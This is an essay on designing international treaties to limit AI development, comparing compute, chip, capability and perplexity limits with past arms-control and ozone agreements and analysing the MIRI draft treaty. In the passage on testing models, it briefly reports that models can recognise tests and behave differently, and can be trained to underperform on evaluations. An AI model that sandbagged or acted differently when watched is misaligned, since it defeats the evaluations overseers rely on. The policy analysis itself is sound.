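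The R Street Institute argues that AI combines both dangers. It says outsiders could not tell a research programme that obeyed a treaty from one that broke it, and that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage" to count. The United States would obey the treaty, but a rival might not, and the United States would then fall behind.

Between 1922 and the end of 1936, the United States and Japan began no new battleships, and Britain began only the two that the naval treaty specifically allowed. For almost fifteen years, all three held back on the weapon that mattered most to the governments that signed. Arms Control Wonk calls the building holiday a "fiction" because the competition moved to other ships. That is a fair description of the naval rivalry as a whole, but the limit on battleships held.

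Japan also warned its partners before it left the treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Tokyo rejected fixed ratios and had asked the other powers to end the treaty jointly. Washington received the formal notice on December 29, 1934 (U.S. Department of State, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, 1934). Under Article XXIII, one country's notice ended the treaty for everyone at the end of 1936, so the others were not left legally bound while Japan built freely. The United States, Britain and France accepted new limits on ship design in 1936, but with a clause that let them respond if an outsider exceeded those limits.

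The R Street Institute also argues that years of planning around the treaty had left its members' navies badly prepared. But the treaty's limits cannot explain most of the American shortfall, because the United States had not built up to them. In 1936 it did not plan to reach full treaty strength until 1942, according to Arms Control Wonk. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to the 1930 naval conference, blamed Congress, the president and public opinion. Stimson was defending his own work, though, and the treaties may have encouraged the public to think new ships unnecessary.

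The rules on bases better support the institute's worry. They left Japan dominant in East Asian waters and made it harder for the American fleet to operate there. Japan also secretly built some ships slightly over the limits, according to 19FortyFive, a defence news site. This cheating was small, because nobody could hide an extra battleship fleet.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the more serious warning about quick agreements. Britain suggested in 1968 that governments negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on both. The superpowers submitted identical drafts in August 1971, and the convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972. It bans developing and possessing biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union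 had a veto.

The Soviet Union then built an enormous secret programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the next year, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials had no right to visit, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it, partly because he saw little military use for them. The United States therefore did not have to give up a biological arsenal to join the Biological Weapons Convention. Dodge and Hochberg suggest that a state can still be at a disadvantage if it obeys a ban, because it learns less about the forbidden weapon than a state that cheats. The convention allows defensive research, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

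The two treaties failed in different ways, and the difference matters for AI. The naval treaty worked for years and ended with two years' notice, which gave its members time to respond, although they used it poorly. The Biological Weapons Convention gave honest members no reliable way to learn that they needed to respond. A treaty that eventually ends may still be worth having, but no state should base its defences on a promise it can't check. A mere promise between the United States and China not to build dangerous AI would resemble the convention, while a limit on large training runs with working verification would be closer to the naval treaty.

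Verification alone would not ensure compliance. The victors of the First World War sent inspectors to Germany, but they could not force it to comply. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the other powers knew about German violations and did little. The 1968 study of interwar treaties even found little relationship between how closely inspectors watched a state and whether it complied, but the strictest inspections applied to defeated countries that had never wanted the limits. The finding is therefore better evidence that imposed treaties lead to cheating than that inspections are useless.

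The institute's distinction between safe talk and dangerous treaties is also hard to apply in practice. The institute praises the Cold War hotline as a tool for crises and not for arms control, but the superpowers signed the nuclear test ban less than seven weeks after agreeing on the hotline in June 1963.

### The agreements nobody signed

The 1968 study warns that interwar treaties offer "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument one chooses to advance." One reason is that signed treaties are much easier to find than abandoned ones. Historians know exactly how long the Washington conference lasted, but they can't measure how long an agreement took if it was never reached. Talks on reducing troops in Central Europe began in 1973 and ended in 1989 without an agreement, and other proposals never led to a meeting.

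Suppose rivals try to settle 100 disputes over weapons. They settle 20 in three months each and 20 in five years each, and never settle the other 60. Someone who studied only the 40 signed treaties would find that agreement took about two and a half years on average and that half of the treaties came quickly. But a government starting a new negotiation would have a one-in-five chance of a quick treaty and a three-in-five chance of none. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

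Comparing what the same governments accepted and refused at the same time partly avoids this bias. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests that governments could detect from outside and left out those that needed inspectors, which points to verification as the obstacle. The 1922 naval treaty limited battleships but not the number of cruisers, although rivals could see both being built. The obstacle there was Britain's desire for many cruisers to protect its trade routes, which inspections would not have changed.

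## How fast a limit on AI goes out of date

Battleships changed slowly enough that a tonnage limit signed in 1922 still restrained navies in 1936. Critics of a quick AI treaty doubt that a limit on AI could last nearly as long. Their lock-in argument has three premises: a binding limit needs something that both sides can count; in AI, whatever they can count loses its link to capability within months; and governments cannot amend treaties that fast. If all three are true, a treaty signed in a hurry would bind its members to a number that soon stopped restraining anything dangerous. The speed of amendment matters only if the first two premises are true.

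### What a treaty can count

Rivals can ban a whole category of weapons instead of setting a numerical ceiling, as the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention did. But only the INF Treaty gave inspectors something to count. To check compliance with any limit, including a ban, rivals need something they can observe.

For AI, the obvious thing to limit was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this appealed to regulators because large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and because formulas known as scaling laws roughly predict how capable a model will be from what goes into it. These advantages were greatest while developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict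 huge amounts of text.

SALT I shows what can happen when negotiators base a limit on what they can see. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, and the United States had 1,054 for its land-based long-range missiles. It was already replacing some of its single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads that could strike separate targets. By 1975 it had 550 of these, so the same 1,054 launchers held 2,154 warheads. The Soviet Union then began deploying multiple-warhead missiles of its own. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have restricted them but never entered into force. START I, which did limit warheads, took effect 22 years after SALT I.

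The SALT I negotiators already knew about multiple warheads. The United States had been deploying them since 1970 and did not want to give up its lead. SALT I is therefore a better precedent for a treaty that limits the wrong thing than for one that new technology makes obsolete. Its cap on launchers still set a high upper limit on the total number of warheads, because a missile can lift only so many. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much capability developers can get from a given amount of compute.

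### How fast training becomes more efficient

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its pace. Most AI tests become too easy within months or years, so they first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then related capability to compute with a simple equation:

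*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within three of Meta's Llama families, because models in the same family shared methods and data. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e* to the power of 0.297/0.168, or about six.

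That estimate is very uncertain. Two of the Llama families imply a rate of four or five, while the third implies twenty, which Ho and colleagues distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. With statistical error included, the three families give a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Choosing models by the quality of their methods instead of their capability gives a central estimate of nine.

The data also end in 2025. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

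### Why running costs fall at a different rate

The price of using AI may be falling even faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of test performance is falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. But that is the price of running a finished model, while Ho and colleagues estimated the number of operations needed to train one.

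Lower running costs don't prove that training an AI model has become cheaper. Running costs also fall when chips become cheaper, competition reduces profits, or developers build smaller models. Developers can often make a small model match a larger one by training it for longer. This lowers the cost of each answer, but training takes more compute than the small model would otherwise have needed.

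The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* cites other estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

At the sixfold yearly rate, a limit on training loosens 36-fold in two years. Using even the slowest of Epoch AI's rates for falling running costs, tenfold a year, would overstate this as 100-fold. Those rates are more relevant to a limit on how many chips a country may use to run AI. The same chips could do much more work each year, though the gain would be smaller than the fall in price because some of the savings come from cheaper chips.

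### A ceiling of 10^24 operations after two years

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, would set a ceiling of 10^24 operations on training runs. If algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, a model trained at the ceiling after *t* years will match one that would have needed 10^24 × *g*^*t* operations at signing. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the ceiling to 10^24 ÷ *g*^*t*. The table gives the results after 24 months.

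| Yearly algorithmic progress | Operations the same model would have needed at signing | Ceiling that would hold capability constant | Time for the ceiling's effective level to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7.6 months |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 months |
| Tenfold | 10^26 | 10^22 | 3.6 months |

At all three rates, a compute ceiling loosens substantially within months. The United States took about five years to double the warheads on its land-based missiles under a fixed number of launchers. At sixfold a year, a compute ceiling would loosen by the same factor in less than five months.

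The parties would also have trouble deciding how far to lower the ceiling. After two years, the correct level is eleven times higher if progress is threefold a year than if it is tenfold. The full range from Ho and colleagues, 1- to 50-fold a year, would put it anywhere between 10^24 and 4 × 10^20. A government that wanted a looser limit could easily find a respectable estimate to support it.

This calculation applies one rate to training runs of every size, which may exaggerate how quickly a low ceiling goes out of date. Many new methods help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. If the effect is strong, a ceiling of 10^24 would go out of date more slowly than the table suggests.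 Developers who had to stay below it would also struggle to discover methods that work only on larger runs.

Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, and this could make the table too optimistic. Distilled models learn from the outputs of a stronger model and can acquire some of its abilities with little compute. Developers under a new ceiling could use existing strong models as teachers.

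### A threshold that misses frontier models

Lawmakers have already run into this problem in domestic law. SB 53, a California law on AI safety, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the most advanced models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer operations than that. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explained that these included some models that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually estimated much higher figures.

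McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 would miss capable models if regulators relied on it alone, IT之家 reported. He said this had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. If algorithmic progress continues at sixfold a year, that tenfold reduction makes up for only about 15 months of it, so regulators would soon have to lower the threshold again.

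Regulators set a reporting threshold, such as 10^26 operations of training compute, to identify the most advanced models, and it stops doing so once such models can be trained with less compute. A ceiling of 10^24 operations would still restrict nearly every leading developer, but it would allow more capable models each year.

The disclosure suggests that a secret project could be smaller than treaty designers assumed. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) notes that some plans would let researchers publish new algorithms because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, those plans are less safe. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more than 10^26 operations. Inspectors might therefore still catch the most dangerous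 runs for a while. But outsiders had misjudged how much compute went into models that a company sells openly, so they would probably do worse with a secret military project.

### Counting chips or testing models

Governments could limit chips instead of individual training runs. Chips are physical objects that factories make in known quantities, and a cap on them would also restrict research experiments and the running of finished models. But newer chips have more computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of its AI chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. Computing power per chip therefore rose by about a fifth in three months, and a treaty that counted only chips would have missed that increase.

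The parties could account for faster chips by counting operations per second rather than chips, since they can measure what each type of chip does. Even then, the limit would miss some of the growth in what the chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, partly because that capacity also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Better algorithms would also loosen a limit on chips, because the same chips could train more capable models.

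A limit on tested capability avoids that problem because it applies to what the model can do, however little compute went into it. Individual tests quickly become too easy, but a combined scale like the one Ho and colleagues built can stay in use as old tests are replaced. The scale still reduces very different skills to one number, so a model could score low overall and be unusually good at designing a weapon.

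Test scores also arrive late, since developers have to train a model before anyone can test it. A sudden rise in scores might warn a rival that progress has sped up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months under realistic conditions. But when they simulated steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time. A government that started a crash programme after every alarm would often be responding to an acceleration that had not happened.

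Rival states would have a further problem because testing requires access to the model. A state could hide its best model or train it to perform badly on the relevant questions. Models can also recognize tests and behave differently in them, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this to become more common.

### A limit on how well models predict text

Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. This measure would take account of some algorithmic progress. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a lower score means better prediction.

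OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

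Better pretraining methods improve this score just as extra compute does, so a developer could not use them to build a stronger model while staying within the limit. For a similar reason, a staff member at METR, an AI testing organization, considered perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

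Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. The most serious is that perplexity does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive feedback. The table combines OpenAI's perplexity figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index developed by Epoch AI (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

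| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI, but others had read the figures similarly. Don't Worry About the Vase had already pointed out that OpenAI's perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. Perplexity then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. A limit based on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but caught much more of it between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

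Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their capability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models. If leading companies' models followed the same pattern, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov cautions that those models might not, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

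Kaplan also objects to that incentive. Companies that could not improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will pursue unintended goals. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily worsen a model's score without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to notice anything that crude, though subtler tricks might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in method.

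Some technical objections are easier to answer. Models divide text into pieces of different lengths. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic's shorter pieces would make its models appear closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Ivanov corrected for this in his calculations, and a treaty could do the same.

Pachocki proposed an agreement among companies, which might accept a shared auditor. Under an agreement between rival states, an inspector would have to run the other side's model on new text and study its training data and methods to rule out tricks. A perplexity limit would track capability somewhat better than a compute ceiling, but verifying it would expose far more secrets.

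### What an outdated ceiling would still do

Even if never amended, a compute ceiling could slow AI development considerably. Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models improved by about 0.55 points a year on their scale, where 0.55 points is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, algorithmic progress would still add about 0.3 points a year. On these central estimates, a fixed ceiling would remove a little under half of the yearly improvement. The range for progress at fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the ceiling could remove most of the yearly improvement or very little of it.

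That would not satisfy a government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from ever appearing, but it could give others time to prepare. Larsen and colleagues support even a flawed limit on perplexity partly for this reason. They also expect that companies could improve an imperfect standard once they had one.

Unused knowledge builds up while the limit is in place, and Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. Suppose algorithms improve sixfold a year under the 10^24 ceiling. After two years, a state that secretly carried out a training run of 10^26 operations would get a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 operations at signing. Secretly breaking the limit would therefore become more valuable each year. An outdated ceiling may then need better verification, just as the runs that matter become smaller and harder for inspectors to spot.

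### Limiting the research itself

A treaty could reduce the overhang by also restricting research on better algorithms. Larsen and colleagues recommend adding such a restriction to any limit on perplexity. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that limits should apply to AI research as well as to training runs, because stolen algorithms could otherwise help China catch up and end the slowdown.

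If this worked, the lock-in argument would be much weaker, since the yearly rate in the table would fall toward one and the ceiling would stay about as strict as when it was set. But research is harder to observe than training, because a new method may begin as an idea and a few small experiments that look like ordinary computing. Governments could more easily restrict the compute available for experiments, which would at least slow the discovery of methods that need large-scale testing.

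States could also look at how much of a lab's research AI is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this, along with how labs allocate compute and oversee AI agents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, according to Faisal. A waiting period does not depend on how many operations the training took, but a rival would have to see inside the company to know whether it was complying.

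### Duties that outlast the numbers

Duties to notify and to admit inspectors can go out of date more slowly than limits on compute. A rule that inspectors may visit a data centre within two days remains clear whatever the chips inside can do. Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could track changes in training methods that a fixed limit doesn't account for. Such access would be much harder for rival governments to accept than for a company that chooses its own evaluators.

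Most of these duties still need a rule for when they apply. If a treaty had required notice of training runs above 10^26 operations, it would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026. The parties could instead require each country to declare its ten largest runs every year, whatever their size. Algorithmic progress would not make that rule obsolete, though a country could omit a secret run. The rule also would not stop anyone from training a larger model. Governments that wanted to prevent that would need a ceiling on the size of runs, and a way to lower it as algorithms improved.

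## Treaty clauses that let limits change

The lock-in argument also assumes that governments cannot amend treaties as fast as AI algorithms improve, which is correct for ordinary amendments. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a third of the members to support holding a conference before the main text can be amended. At the conference, a majority of all members must vote for the change and none against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. But the same article has a quicker route for technical changes, and other treaties have several more ways to change a limit without starting again.

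### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

The simplest device is an expiry date, which forces the parties to renew a limit, replace it or let it lapse. In July 1899, governments meeting in The Hague banned the dropping of projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years (*Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*). Russia had suggested the topic when there was much speculation about future aircraft, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. An American delegate, William Crozier, argued for a temporary ban. Balloons were too inaccurate to be useful, but he thought later aircraft might be precise enough to shorten wars.

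The ban took effect on September 4, 1900 and ended five years later, after the Wright brothers had flown, according to the Dutch treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*). Governments did not agree to renew it until October 1907, when the *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907) extended it to the end of a third peace conference, which never met. The renewal applied only if every country in a war had joined, and Germany, France and Russia did not sign it, so it did not restrain bombing in the First World War.

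The Hague ban's reference to "similar" new methods could cover aeroplanes, but the ban lost political support. An expiry date makes governments reconsider a limit, and by then some of them may want the weapon. When New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia had no binding replacement.

A scheduled review is safer in one respect, because the limit stays in force if the parties cannot agree. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years but have never amended it, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They add that reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention have mostly produced non-binding confidence-building measures. Reviews therefore give governments regular opportunities to change a treaty but do not make it easier to change.

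### When states choose short agreements

States choose how long an agreement lasts partly according to how unsure they are about its effects. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats an expiry date as insurance. A government that fears an agreement will work against it if circumstances change may refuse a permanent agreement but accept a fixed term. In Koremenos's model, states are more likely to choose a fixed term when they are more uncertain or more averse to risk, and less likely when a fixed term is burdensome. A random sample of agreements from four areas of international relations strongly supported these predictions.

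An earlier paper by Koremenos, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models renegotiation. The parties start out unsure how an agreement will divide the gains, and they learn from experience. The more uncertain they are, the more they want a short term and a chance to renegotiate. But renegotiation becomes less attractive if there is a lot of noise, Koremenos's term for variation in results for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

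An AI treaty would have both problems. Washington and Beijing could not know which of them a compute ceiling would hurt more, which favours a short treaty. But the evidence they would use to renegotiate is very noisy. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from none to fiftyfold. The research describes what states tend to choose, but a short agreement can suit both governments without restraining either for long.

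### A ban with a separate list

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention separated the ban from the technical details. Members may not use any toxic chemical as a weapon, even one the treaty does not list. Annexed lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that members must declare and inspectors must check. The *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), from the OPCW, which carries out the convention, notes that the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons."

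Changing a list does not require ratification. The organization's director-general evaluates a proposal within 60 days, and its Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the council recommends the change and no member objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the members. This should take about a year at most. If a member objects, the next conference of all members decides.

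The first change to the lists took longer. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent that was not on the lists. In October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). The council recommended the change in January 2019, but one member objected. Russia had meanwhile proposed its own additions, which also met an objection.

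According to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia opposed a Western proposal to add chemicals to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists until other members accepted Russia's alternative. The conference adopted both proposals in November 2019, and they took effect on June 7, 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal. These were the first changes to the lists since the convention took effect in 1997. Even this technical update became a small bargain, in which each side accepted the other's chemicals in exchange for listing its own.

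The delay did limited harm because using Novichok as a weapon was illegal throughout. Only the duties to declare it and admit inspectors had to wait. An AI treaty could copy this by banning a dangerous kind of system in general terms and using a compute threshold only to decide what inspectors check. The general ban would be harder to apply than the one on chemical weapons, because chemists can identify a nerve agent in a sample, but no agreed test shows before training that a model will be too dangerous.

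### How the ozone treaty tightened its own limits

Governments dealt with ozone-damaging chemicals through a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves specific limits to later agreements called protocols. They sequenced the diplomacy within a single legal structure, adopting the Vienna Convention in March 1985 and the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) two and a half years later. The first limits applied from July 1989, more than four years after the framework. At the sixfold annual rate, a compute ceiling would loosen about 2,100-fold in that time.

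Once the protocol was in force, its adjustment clause let members change limits much faster. They must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. If they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can approve it, provided this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The change needs no ratification by legislatures and binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after the United Nations sends formal notice.

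The members used this clause to turn a modest limit into a ban. The original protocol would have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of the chemicals, by the end of the century. After adjustments in 1990 and 1992, developed countries had to stop producing and consuming them by 1996, except for essential uses and some production for developing countries.

Adjustments took somewhat more than six months to take effect because the waiting period starts with the formal notice rather than the decision. Those adopted on June 29, 1990 took effect on March 7, 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission). For the adjustments of November 1992, the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives September 22, 1993. Members adopted another set on December 7, 1995, most of which took effect on August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

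The adjustment clause covers only substances already on the protocol's lists. To add a new one, members need a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties to an AI treaty with a similar clause could quickly lower a ceiling on training compute. But if developers found a way to make models more dangerous without more training compute, the parties would need to limit something else, which would require the slower amendment procedure.

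### Comparing the clauses with algorithmic progress

The table shows how much a compute ceiling would loosen while the parties waited for each kind of change, if algorithms improved sixfold a year.

| Device | Time before the change applies | Loosening in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment, from formal notice | 6 months | 2.4-fold |
| Montreal adjustments of 1990, 1992 and 1995, from decision | 8 to 10 months | 3.3- to 4.4-fold |
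| Chemical list, if nobody objects | about 12 months | 5.9-fold |
| Chemical list, first actual change | almost 20 months | 19-fold |
| Five-year term or five-yearly review | 5 years | about 7,800-fold |

The times for Montreal leave out the six months' notice before a meeting. If they are counted from the proposal, the three adjustments would have allowed a ceiling to loosen by a factor of 8 to 11, still far less than under a five-year term.

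Regular adjustments also stop the loosening from accumulating. Suppose the parties meet once a year and each new ceiling takes effect six months later, so it applies from month six to month eighteen after the decision. If they choose the number that will be right at month twelve, the ceiling will be at most about 2.4 times too strict, at the start, and 2.4 times too loose, at the end. This assumes that they know the rate of progress and agree every year.

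### The MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a comprehensive AI treaty is a draft that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would stop progress toward artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later.

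The draft sets three limits on training, measured in operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, if it further trains a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Free |

A run of 10^22 operations would take about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have to bring every cluster larger than that under monitoring within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored facility. Developers seeking approval for a run would have to give the treaty's technical body access to all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began. These rules would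 settle doubts about compliance by exposing almost everything, so the transparency-security trade-off would be severe.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 operations because they expected models trained with less to be safe with the algorithms of 2025. This was already below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. They wanted to leave some room for better algorithms, but if algorithms become six times as efficient each year, that room will soon be gone. At that rate, a treaty signed in December 2026 with the same limit would allow about eleven times as much effective training compute as one signed in August 2025.

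The draft treaty would therefore limit research as well. It would restrict work on training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on ways of training across scattered sites that inspectors could miss. The technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Medical and other specialized AI could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

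Scher and colleagues regard this as unwelcome but necessary. They assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, which is half the more recent estimate. Even at that rate, the size of cluster that inspectors need to watch would shrink by two-thirds each year. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to train a dangerous model.

To check the research ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Tracking that many people is plausible, but it will become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because inspectors would then also have to know what existing models were working on. Scher and colleagues think this would be much harder to monitor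 than whether someone is training a new model.

Under the draft treaty, the technical body can change the thresholds and most definitions, but any member of an Executive Council can veto a change. At first, the council's only members are the United States and China. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Larger amendments need only the council's consensus, and a conference reviews the whole treaty every three years.

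On paper this is faster than any of the older treaties. The director-general could respond to a new algorithm almost immediately, as long as both governments supported the change within a month. At the sixfold rate, a compute ceiling loosens by only about 16 percent in 30 days.

### If Washington and Beijing cannot agree

If either the United States or China wants to lower the ceiling and the other refuses, the old ceiling stays in force. Better algorithms then make it effectively six times looser in a year, and 216 times looser by the first review conference. A government that benefits from those algorithms could get a weaker limit by withholding its consent. The Montreal Protocol avoids this by letting a large majority bind the rest, but in a treaty run by two countries, a majority requires both to agree.

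The damage would be smaller at first than these figures suggest, because either country's inspectors could refuse any run above 10^22 operations. A government worried about new algorithms could therefore block runs on the other side's territory even if the ceiling stayed at 10^24. But it could not block runs below 10^22, which would be unmonitored and would also become more capable. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, a run just under 10^22 would match what a 10^24 run could do at the start after about two years and seven months. At threefold a year, it would take a little over four years.

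Deadlock could also stop investigations. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, need the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Copying that rule would let either government insist on an inspection, because the suspected country would have only half the votes in a council of two. The draft already caps these visits at 20 a year in any one country, which would limit how far a rival could abuse the right.

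The remaining options are dangerous. Under the draft, a party with credible evidence of forbidden development can take "protective actions," which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The council is supposed to judge afterwards whether an action was justified, but the council's only two members might be the attacker and its target. A country can also leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

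The exit terms would make some governments reluctant to join. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful loses more by accepting terms that make leaving harder, because it gives up the chance to bargain again from a stronger position. The United States and China may both expect to be stronger in AI later.

Negotiators could reduce the risk of deadlock by writing scheduled reductions into the treaty. The Montreal Protocol partly worked this way, with CFC limits that fell on fixed dates whether or not members met. An AI treaty could divide its compute ceiling by six each year unless both governments agreed to a different number. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the ceiling would be 2.8 times too loose after two years, compared with 100 times if it had stayed the same. If they improved threefold a year, it would be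 four times too strict after two years.

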